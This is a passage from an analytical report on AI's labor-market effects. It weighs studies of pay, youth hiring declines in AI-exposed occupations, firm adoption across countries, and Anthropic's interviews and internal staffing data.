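Even the result for pay rests on very few occupations. According to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026), only 11 of the 321 occupations were highly exposed. The usual formula for standard errors tends to understate the uncertainty when one group is that small. The breakdowns by type of worker are weaker still. Edlich and Slok report that pay fell by 24.3% in service occupations, but they advise caution about this result. For blue-collar occupations, the same set of estimates implies that exposure multiplied employment by more than seven. That estimate is implausible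 and not statistically significant, but it shows how little data some subgroups contain.

The exposure scores are another source of doubt. They come from the use of one company's product, and Bick and colleagues have shown that chat records often assign work to the wrong tasks. Edlich and Slok compared five exposure measures and found correlations of only 0.55 to 0.65 between Anthropic's and the other four, which had correlations of 0.66 to 0.87 with one another. They argue that Anthropic's measure is the most accurate because it records real use, and that its gaps make their estimate conservative. The estimate would be conservative if missing AI use were the only problem, but if the scores also put some occupations in the wrong group, the bias could go either way. With 11 occupations, moving two or three could change the result considerably. Edlich and Slok partly checked this by repeating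 the analysis with cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6.

BLS cautions that the survey behind the wage data is designed to give a detailed picture of pay at one time and is less useful for comparing years, partly because each year's figures pool about three years of responses. The 2024 figures can therefore include pay collected in 2022.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, told CNBC that the sample was too small for a convincing conclusion, according to *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He also said that if AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies may spend the savings in other parts of the business and bid up pay there. The pay gap between exposed and other workers would then widen even if programmers' pay didn't fall. Difference-in-differences can't show whether the gap widened because exposed workers lost pay or because other workers gained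 it.

Most other studies don't find lower pay. The Danish studies found no change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that US employers had responded to AI mainly by changing employment rather than pay, the reverse of Apollo's conclusion. A US survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, which Frank and colleagues cite, found slightly higher wages in occupations that use AI more and no drop in job openings.

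Frank and colleagues provide some unexpected support for Apollo. They found that graduates entering more exposed occupations still earn more in their first job, but that this advantage was about 70% smaller after ChatGPT's release than before it. The salaries are estimates that the data company Revelio Labs makes from job titles, employers and similar information, so they may differ from the graduates' actual pay. And because the comparison uses ChatGPT's release date, the researchers' objections to other studies apply to it as well.

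Average pay can also rise when employers stop hiring. Suppose a firm has eight experienced clerks earning $50,000 and four junior ones earning $35,000, for an average of $45,000. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $50,000. A wage study would record an 11% increase, although nobody got a raise and a third of the jobs are gone. Rising average pay in an exposed occupation therefore doesn't show that its workers are doing well, unless the researcher follows the same people over time.

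Economy-wide figures can't settle the question either. Workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI would lower this share if it shifted income from workers to the owners of machines, but the share was falling long before chatbots existed, and many researchers attribute the decline to decades of earlier automation.

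### What a null result leaves open

A null result means that a study found no effect it could distinguish from chance. It is stronger evidence that there is no effect if the study was likely to detect a real one, and errors in exposure scores make detection less likely.

Suppose AI raised unemployment by two percentage points among the workers it affects. If exposure scores identified those workers perfectly, a study would find a gap of two points between the exposed group and the comparison group. But if only half of the "exposed" group and a tenth of the comparison group are affected, unemployment rises by 1 point in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The study then finds a gap of 0.8 points, which is below the one point that Anthropic's test can detect. The disagreements between exposure measures suggest that errors of this size are quite possible, especially among office jobs.

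Brookings argues more broadly that research on AI and jobs is at an early stage. Its review calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature, but it also considers reassuring findings weak evidence about the future. Earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic statistics, because firms had to reorganize their work to get much benefit from them. When Brookings wrote, fewer than a fifth of US firms used AI in any way, according to a Census Bureau survey. The review also warns of "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study whatever the available data cover. Employment by occupation is easy to study, which may be why there is so much research on it and so little on how people move between jobs after AI disrupts their work.

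AI may not follow the slow pattern of earlier technologies, which makes old data even less useful. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task that leading AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continued, the length grew more than twentyfold between October 2025, when their data end, and December 2026. Most of the evidence describes how chatbots affected jobs from 2023 to 2025 and is much less informative about agents that can finish a day's work by themselves. Frank and colleagues present their finding as a description of the past, not a forecast. They add that studies comparing exposure and employment over successive periods have started to find associations that were not there earlier.

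The null results are still useful because they come from household surveys, insurance claims and administrative records in two countries, and a very large effect would probably have shown up in at least one of these sources. More recent figures also don't show mass layoffs. The economist Guy Berger reported in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (September 24, 2026) that new claims for unemployment insurance had been below 200,000 for two weeks in a row. Job postings on Indeed were higher than a year earlier for the first time in almost four years.

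But employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. To detect that, researchers need to know which firms have adopted AI and whom those firms hire. Researchers can link the two in Denmark because the statistical office asks firms about AI and monthly records cover every wage payment. American researchers mostly have to use data that cover either payrolls or AI use, but not both.

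## Hiring of young workers

When employers shrink by not replacing people who leave, this mostly hurts job seekers, many of them young. The evidence that hiring of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI is stronger than the evidence of job losses among workers in general, but researchers disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

### ADP's payroll records

The main US evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford use monthly records from a subset of those firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They match job titles to occupations and sort the occupations into five groups by their 2023 β scores. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, but that is still far more young workers than in a household survey.

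In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16% since late 2022 relative to employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. This estimate controls for shocks to each firm. If a bank cuts its whole staff by 10% because business is bad, the control removes that cut, and the estimate compares only the bank's young workers in exposed jobs with its young workers in other jobs. In simple headcounts, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 6% by September 2025, while employment of older workers had risen 6% to 9%.

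Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen released their revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*, in August 2026. They found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

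The researchers changed their headline measure between the 16% and 19% estimates of the gap, so the two are not directly comparable. The 19% compares growth rates without controlling for anything. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

### What a 19% relative fall means

In November 2022, about 57% of young workers in the sample were in the two most AI-exposed of five groups of occupations. Employment of young workers then fell 11% in those two groups and rose 10% in the other three.

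| Young workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | 110 |

Exposed occupations have 51 young workers, 19% fewer than the 63 they would have had. But the total number of young workers fell by only 2%.

Employment in exposed jobs can fall relative to other jobs without shrinking. If exposed employment had stayed at 57 and other employment had grown from 43 to 53, the gap would again be 19%, but there would be 10% more young workers than before. The government's household survey looks more like this case. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers in exposed and other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. It gives a relative fall of roughly 12% to 13%, although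 the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed.

Relative figures can also count the same person twice. Suppose five of the 57 take less exposed jobs instead. Exposed employment falls 9% and other employment rises 12%, so exposed employment falls 18% relative to other employment, though all 100 people still have work. This probably isn't the main explanation for the ADP result. In less exposed occupations, employment grew at about the same rate for young workers as for older ones, so those occupations don't seem to have absorbed an unusual number of young people.

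### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also counted how many people joined and left each firm. Since 2022, both rates have fallen for workers of all ages. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Layoffs would have had the opposite effect, so the employment gap between the two groups came from hiring.

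Slower hiring quickly reduces employment in this age group because workers leave it when they turn 26. If a firm with eight workers spread evenly between 22 and 25 stops hiring, it will have about four in that age range after two years, even if nobody quits or is dismissed. A general hiring slowdown would therefore reduce employment most among young workers, whatever its cause. It might also reduce it more in exposed occupations, since these often require a degree and people enter them later. The Stanford researchers reply that they find a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

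### What became weaker in the new version

For the August 2026 paper, the researchers improved the way they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores, and filled in missing occupations from workers' own job histories. The simple headcounts barely changed. But the estimates that control for shocks to each firm turned out to be sensitive to these changes:

| Young employment relative to the least exposed fifth, controlling for firm shocks | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
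|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11% (p = 0.02) | −10% (p = 0.02) |
| New data, same rules for including firms | −5% (p = 0.26) | −12% (p = 0.02) |
| New data, looser rules | −7% (p = 0.03) | −11% (p = 0.003) |

The *p*-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect. Under the original rules, the result for the most exposed occupations is no longer distinguishable from chance, and it is less than half the size of the result for the next most exposed group. If AI were the cause, one would expect the largest effect where exposure is highest, but the 2023 scores may be poor at ranking exposed occupations against one another.

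The sample isn't representative of the country either. It contains too many large firms and too many exposed occupations. To check it, the researchers compared it with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, for the years 2022 to 2024. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Sector | ADP | Census survey |
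|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources give similar figures for white-collar industries but different ones for schools, hospitals and government. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, which explains some of the difference, but the gap in the unweighted responses is still only about 5 points. The 19% is therefore a reasonable estimate for large private employers of office workers, but probably too high for the whole economy.

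### Evidence from other sources

Anthropic's labor market study tracked survey respondents from month to month and counted how many 22-to-25-year-olds started a new job. The rate for unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month, while the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. The two rates began to diverge in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 saw no such fall.

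Those young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found work in other occupations or gone back to school. Survey data on job changes is also often wrong, for example when a respondent describes the same job differently in different months.

Dominski and Lee, in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that fewer young workers without a degree moved from non-employment into exposed occupations, while those already there were no more likely to leave. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, which would fit employers that stop hiring but don't dismiss anyone. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

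A study from France's central bank, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), similarly found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist. Fewer permanent contracts ended, too. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. A firm that loses fewer people can hire fewer and stay the same size, but it becomes harder to get a job there.

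French news coverage made the result sound more like a count of jobs lost to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. But hiring of young people can fall for many reasons, and only the additional fall in exposed occupations could be due to AI. Some of the fall in permanent contracts could also come from a shift to temporary ones.

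The pattern is similar elsewhere in Europe. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job* (2026) attributes the overall decline in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but finds that young people were losing ground in exposed occupations while employment of older workers rose. An Irish government report, described by Gizmodo, found that the adjustment to AI had come mainly through hiring rather than displacement of existing workers.

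Canada is the main exception. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the weaker hiring of young people. Their hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is good evidence that something besides AI is holding back young Canadians. AI could still have a smaller additional effect, which would appear as a larger fall in exposed jobs. In the US sample, by contrast, employment of young workers grew in less exposed occupations.

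### AI and beginners' tasks

Employers often give beginners tasks that are easy to explain and check. For example, a junior analyst fills in a spreadsheet and a senior analyst interprets it. If AI can fill in the spreadsheet, the firm has less reason to hire a junior analyst but no reason yet to dismiss the senior one. That would explain both the age pattern and the absence of layoffs.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by overall Claude use and by the shares of that use that are automation and augmentation, analyzing all three together. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation of automation (a typical difference between occupations) went with about 10% lower employment. The difference was about 4% at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Augmentation made no clear difference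 for young workers but went with slightly higher employment for those over 40. Newer Claude data gave much the same result.

Higher interest rates or remote work would be unlikely to produce this combination. However, the labels are rough, as the classification of feedback loops shows, and they describe how people used Claude in 2025 and later. An employer that had already stopped hiring juniors might well have then automated more of the work juniors had done.

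The researchers also had a language model score ADP's job titles on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which language models learn from text, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations where tacit knowledge matters. The result for young workers disappears when the researchers account for how many workers in an occupation have degrees.

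Some evidence ties the decline to places and firms that use AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. High-use states also have more technology companies, so this is weak evidence by itself. A study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger is more informative because it looks within firms. It found slower hiring of junior workers, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).

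By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, removing the simple tasks from a job should leave fewer people qualified for it and raise its pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure to AI and young workers' starting pay. This doesn't clearly support the prediction, but pay usually takes a while to adjust.

### Over-hiring and interest rates

Critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as the first version of the ADP study appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Some critics argue that the decline reflects the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and that firms would have cut back even without AI.

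The ADP records provide a partial test of whether the pandemic boom explains the decline, because some firms' data go back to 2018. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points, returning to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then dropping about 17 points below it. If the pandemic boom were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

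Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms lowers it only slightly. These results also make the change in the tax treatment of software development an unlikely cause.

Over-hiring could still have a longer effect than this test allows for. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 may have a surplus of 28-year-olds today, and since few workers are quitting, it may not need new graduates for years. In computer programming, output has risen while employment has fallen in both the US and France, according to INSEE (2026), France's statistics office. This is evidence against weak demand for software as the cause, but it is consistent with both AI making programmers more productive and firms working off surplus staff.

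Interest rates are a more difficult alternative to rule out, because they began to rise only eight months before ChatGPT's release. To test this explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added an estimate of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and did the same for other rival explanations. The estimates are for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed:

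| Factor taken into account | Difference in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make no difference in this test, and the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. But the sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so they may not capture how a software or consulting firm responded in 2022.

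In February 2026 the Stanford researchers published a reply on timing. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* recounts their finding that, after controlling for shocks to each firm, the decline became statistically visible only in 2024, well after interest rates had risen. This does not rule out an effect of interest rates, which can take a long time to influence hiring. But the gap has kept widening since rates began to fall, which is harder to explain if rates are the main cause.

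### Graduates and remote work

Controlling for education changes the estimate most, cutting it by half. In a second sample of firms, it cuts the estimate from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically significant. If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the estimate without the control wrongly includes that harm. But if AI is best at what people learn in college, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

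The data give some support to each explanation. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young employment has declined whether or not the occupation is highly exposed, which suggests a general problem for graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment of workers up to age 30 has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed. Worse education during the pandemic can't easily explain that difference.

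Remote work may also make firms less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train from a distance. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that AI exposure mostly stopped predicting weaker junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow their method as closely as possible with ADP payroll data and found that AI exposure was the stronger predictor. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and measured seniority by job role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. Fairlie and Wu, who used neither data source, found some evidence of a link between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and remote work.

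### Hiring less because of what AI might do

Employers can stop hiring before they have a working AI system. An employer who expects to need fewer clerks in three years has a reason not to hire one now, particularly on a permanent contract that is expensive to end. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. Such expectations would reduce permanent hiring with little change in total employment, as in the French study, but so would gradual automation.

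Exposure scores can't distinguish a fall in hiring caused by AI doing the work from one caused by managers expecting it to, because managers who decide not to hire may share the raters' beliefs about what AI can do. Young employment would then fall most in high-scoring occupations even if AI had not yet taken over any of the work. The difference matters for young people because hiring would recover if the managers turned out to be wrong.

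Executives' public statements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs, since firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons, according to DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Each explanation implies something different about which firms hire less, and when:

| Main cause | What one would expect | Data needed |
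|---|---|---|
| AI does beginners' tasks | Junior hiring falls after a firm starts using AI for those tasks, while its output holds up | Payrolls linked to the dates when firms adopted AI |
| Over-hiring | Hiring falls most at firms that grew fastest in 2021–22, and recovers as surplus staff leave | Each firm's headcount since before the pandemic |
| Interest rates | Hiring recovers after rates fall, with the largest recovery at firms that depend on borrowing | Payrolls linked to firms' debts |
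| Expectations about AI | Hiring falls before a firm uses AI, and recovers if AI disappoints | Surveys of firms' plans linked to their later hiring |

ADP removes the firms' identities from its records, so the researchers can't find out which firms use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every job in the country each month, with the worker's age and occupation.

Comparing hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't is a difficult way to measure AI's effect, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A firm that is short of money may both freeze hiring and buy software to make up for it. Firms that haven't adopted AI may also already be hiring less in anticipation of it, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. A more convincing test would use something that changes firms' access to AI for reasons unrelated to their hiring, such as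 a software supplier adding an AI feature for some customers earlier than for others.

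## What firms that adopt AI have done

Multinational companies offer something close to a test of how AI affects hiring, because when a company adopts AI, its offices abroad will probably get it too, whatever their own hiring plans were. Studying employers also brings researchers closer to managers' decisions about whether AI takes over a worker's tasks or helps with them. Firms can make opposite choices about the same occupation, even though its exposure score is usually the same at every firm.

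### Offices abroad

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) analyzed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Chandar also co-wrote the ADP study of young workers. The researchers inferred which companies had adopted AI from their ads for jobs that involved using generative AI, then compared these companies' foreign affiliates with a control group of similar affiliates. The comparison is fair as long as the parent company's reasons for adopting AI have little to do with staffing at a particular office abroad.

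Junior employees came to make up a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew while junior employment did not fall much. Total employment seems to have grown modestly. Senior employment shifted toward occupations exposed to AI, while junior employment seems to have shifted away from them, though the junior shift is less certain.

To explain such changes, Chandar and Klein Teeselink use a model that splits them into two parts:

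change in demand for a type of worker = firm-wide productivity effect + change in that type's tasks

The first part works like the productivity effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and is the same for every type of worker. The second part is negative for workers whose tasks AI takes over and positive for those who gain tasks.

Suppose an office has 40 juniors and 60 seniors, and after adopting AI it has 40 and 66. The junior share has fallen from 40% to 38%, although no junior jobs were lost. If higher productivity raised demand for both groups by 4%, then AI's effect on their tasks must have lowered demand for juniors by 4% and raised demand for seniors by 6%. If there was no productivity effect, juniors' tasks were unaffected and the full 10% rise for seniors came from AI's effect on their tasks. The headcounts fit both explanations, so the split between the two effects depends on what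 else goes into the model. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found signs of modest productivity gains. If those gains are real, AI's effect on juniors' tasks slightly reduced demand for juniors, even though junior employment was flat.

These results look milder than the ADP results, in which employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell outright. Both could be right, because the 41-country study counts all of a firm's junior staff, including those whose work AI hardly affects.

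Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of AI adoption. A firm that gives everyone a chatbot but doesn't mention it in an ad counts as a non-adopter, which should make the estimated effects too small. The estimates could also be too large, because a company that advertises for people who can use AI may be expanding and looking for experienced staff anyway, and it may follow the same strategy in all its offices. Studying affiliates abroad reduces this second problem but doesn't remove it.

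### Exposure spread thinly or concentrated

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, economists at Yale, Northwestern and MIT, found that a firm's demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of the occupation's tasks to AI rises. But for a given average, demand is higher if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, and this can offset the fall.

Suppose two workers each have five equally long tasks. AI can do a fifth of each of the first worker's tasks, and all of one of the second worker's tasks but none of the other four. Average exposure is 20% for both. The second worker can drop the automated task and spend the time on the other four, while the first has no task that AI can't partly do.

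This is close to the bottleneck models. Each task in Anthropic's records is either covered or not, so an occupation that just passes the one-quarter line still has about three-quarters of its listed tasks for workers to move to, while an occupation with full coverage has none. By this reasoning, each further task that AI takes over hurts workers more than the last, and a rise in coverage from 75% to 100% should hurt them much more than a rise from 0% to 25%.

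Hampole and colleagues also found little effect on total employment, because firms that became more productive with AI grew. Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so most of the technology they studied was older machine learning, such as systems that predict sales or detect fraud. Language models can do more of the tasks in an office job, so workers probably have fewer other tasks to shift to.

Evidence on AI agents is only starting to arrive. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that firms more exposed to agents had slower growth in job postings afterward, even after controlling for general AI exposure, industry, sales growth and research spending. But exposure is not the same as adoption, and a firm that posts fewer jobs may also be losing fewer people.

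### Interviews at 58 companies

None of these data sets records what managers were thinking. The best source for that is a set of 66 interviews that Anthropic's researchers conducted at 58 US companies that use Claude, published in November 2026. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the companies included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies, publishers and manufacturers, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy.

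Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that about two-thirds of the companies studied were hiring less because of AI. Ten were hiring more, mainly to roll out AI tools. Interviewees at only two companies described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

"Hiring less" usually meant that a company expected to grow without adding the staff it would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from leaving jobs unfilled after people resigned. A company that grows from 100 employees to 105, when it would otherwise have grown to 120, is hiring less but still has more employees than before. The 120 is also only a manager's guess, so the two-thirds figure can't be converted into a number of lost jobs.

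Neely describes two companies that used AI in different ways and ended up hiring fewer people. One automated its document checks, using an agent to apply its approval rules, and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. At the other, executives started running their own database queries with AI's help, and the company decided it didn't need junior analysts. The executives' conversations with AI might well have counted as augmentation, since it was helping them do something new, but the analysts' jobs were still lost.

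Contractors seem to have done worse than employees. *Anthropic describes current organizational situations* (De Villa, 2026) contains a ChatGPT summary of the full interview report, so its figures need some caution. The summary lists nine companies that cut contracted work such as software development and customer service, much of it offshore, and five that pushed out employees who would not adopt AI. US employment statistics would not include the offshore losses.

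Contract work is easy to replace partly because a firm can just stop buying it. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms' spending, estimates that firms replacing online freelancers with AI spent 4 to 5 cents on AI for each dollar of labor they replaced. The full cost is higher, because spending records leave out employees' time writing instructions and checking results. The study also cautions that total demand for labor could be rising even as firms replace some of it, for example because they need people to run the AI.

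### Where companies found the value

Most of the companies Anthropic interviewed were more interested in output than in savings. In the ChatGPT summary, 55% of the uses that the researchers could classify increased output and 19% cut costs. These are shares of the examples from interviews, and a few large savings could be worth more than many small gains. Interviewees may also prefer to talk about growth.

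Interviewees connected the most valuable uses of AI with reorganizing work. Faisal reports that some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process. Others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code, judging which sales to pursue and making strategic decisions.

Where companies didn't reorganize, speeding up a task often brought no wider benefit. De Villa's summary describes an accountant who used AI to build a prototype for part of an audit. Putting it into use required an outside vendor, and months later nobody was using it. At another company, Faisal reports, enthusiastic employees sent the IT department large numbers of AI-written instructions, one seven pages long.

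Such cases make it plausible that reorganization causes the gains, but the interviews can't prove it. A company that gains a lot from AI has more reason to redesign jobs around it, and a well-run company may be better at both using AI and redesigning jobs.

Companies also made different choices about beginners. A law firm in De Villa's summary realized that if AI wrote the first drafts, junior lawyers would lose a way of learning to judge legal writing, so it had them revise the drafts with senior lawyers. The company that gave up junior analysts faced a similar problem, because analysts learn what to question by writing queries and defending the results. It saved their salaries but may have to pay for experienced analysts from elsewhere in ten years. If most firms make that choice, there will be fewer experienced analysts to hire. Each firm bears only part of the harm from that shortage,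 so firms will tend to train too few people.

### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic is the company studied in most detail. In their October 2026 paper on its workforce, Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, staff surveys, calendars, interview scorecards and logs of Claude use.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the paper at length, gives these shares for junior staff:

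| | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Technical share of all staff | 61% | 56% |

The company tripled in size in a year, so a falling junior share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior staff. For every 100 employees at the start, about 61 were technical, and 13 of those were junior. If the shares changed over the same period as the headcount, there are now 300 employees, of whom 168 are technical and about 24 are junior. The number of junior technical staff would then have grown by over 80%, while the number of other technical staff tripled. The junior share of technical hires fell faster, from 27% to 9%, so the number of junior hires also fell unless technical hiring at least tripled.

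In April 2026, about a third of managers of machine-learning staff and a fifth of managers of software engineers said they were hiring less because of AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told an interviewer that the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

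By Anthropic's own measures, output per person rose a great deal. Engineers submitted code changes at five times the rate of six months earlier. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how the researchers tried to isolate the effect of AI. They compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so, allowing for differences between individuals and between months. The adopters' output rose quickly after they switched. Engineers deleted or reversed AI-written code within 90 days about as often as code they had written by hand.

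However, the engineers chose when to adopt, and some may have done so just as they started a project that required a lot of code. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that more code does not necessarily mean better code or more business. An agent may split work into ten changes that a person would have submitted as two.

### Six agent hours for each human hour

Wilmers and colleagues calculated a ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour. They added up the running time of sessions that employees directed, left out any wait of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. This works out to 240 agent hours per employee per week, equivalent to six agents running throughout the working day.

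The ratio doesn't mean that agents do six-sevenths of the work, because an agent hour and a human hour produce different things. The count also seems to include shorter waits, which may add up to considerable time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person.

That is why Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. They calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

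| Department | Hours to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Engineers don't have time to read most of what their agents produce, so they write tests, have one agent check another, or trust the result. The share of employees' Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) incorrectly reported this as 22% of employees' time, but an employee may spend much of the week outside Claude sessions.

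Hochstein, a software engineer, points out that the paper never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little compared with an idle employee. Attention is a serious bottleneck only if the waiting work is worth doing. If it is, people who can decide what to ask for and recognize a bad answer become more valuable, and people who mainly carry out instructions become less valuable. Anthropic's interviewers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy.

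So far the company has mostly moved people to other work when AI took over their tasks. A team that wrote short texts for its website began using AI to write them in spring 2026, then switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than they were in 2025. Wilmers and colleagues admit that moving employees does not help people the company never hired.

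### What a customer sample can show

The interviews could be biased in either direction because Anthropic's customers differ from other firms. All 58 companies use Claude, so those that tried AI and gave up, or never tried it, are missing. Only some of the companies Anthropic approached agreed to take part, and one in the middle of unpopular layoffs would have had good reason to decline, which could make layoffs look rarer than they are. But keen users of AI probably feel its effects on hiring earlier than most, so two-thirds is likely too high for firms in general.

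Anthropic is even less typical. Its staff know the tools better than almost anyone, much of their work is software, and many of them own shares in the company, so they gain when AI makes it more productive. Above all, demand for its product has grown so fast that it could keep nearly everyone busy. An insurer with the same number of policies every year could adopt the same agents and have no other work for the people whose tasks they took over. The absence of layoffs at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at the insurer.

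Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the staff study, which came out as Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. A report that AI does the work of many employees is good advertising for a firm that sells AI. The finding of fewer junior hires is less flattering and therefore somewhat more credible, though investors may like it.

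The change in Anthropic's mix of staff is the finding most likely to apply to other firms. The 41-country study, which doesn't depend on any AI company's data, also found that the junior share of staff fell while the number of junior staff fell little or not at all. Payroll records of young workers suggest weaker hiring in exposed jobs. Anthropic's staff records can't show how quickly other firms will follow or whether their total employment will grow as Anthropic's did.

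### The same tasks, different staffing

Suppose a firm has ten clerks, and AI takes over tasks that fill 40% of their day. What the firm does next depends on its customers, on what it costs to use the AI, and on what managers do with the time:

| Situation | Clerks the firm needs |
|---|---|
| The amount of work stays the same | 6 |
| The amount of work grows by two-thirds | 10 |
| The amount stays the same, and checking the AI takes a quarter of the time saved | 7 |
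| The amount stays the same, and the firm takes back work that three contractors did | 9 |

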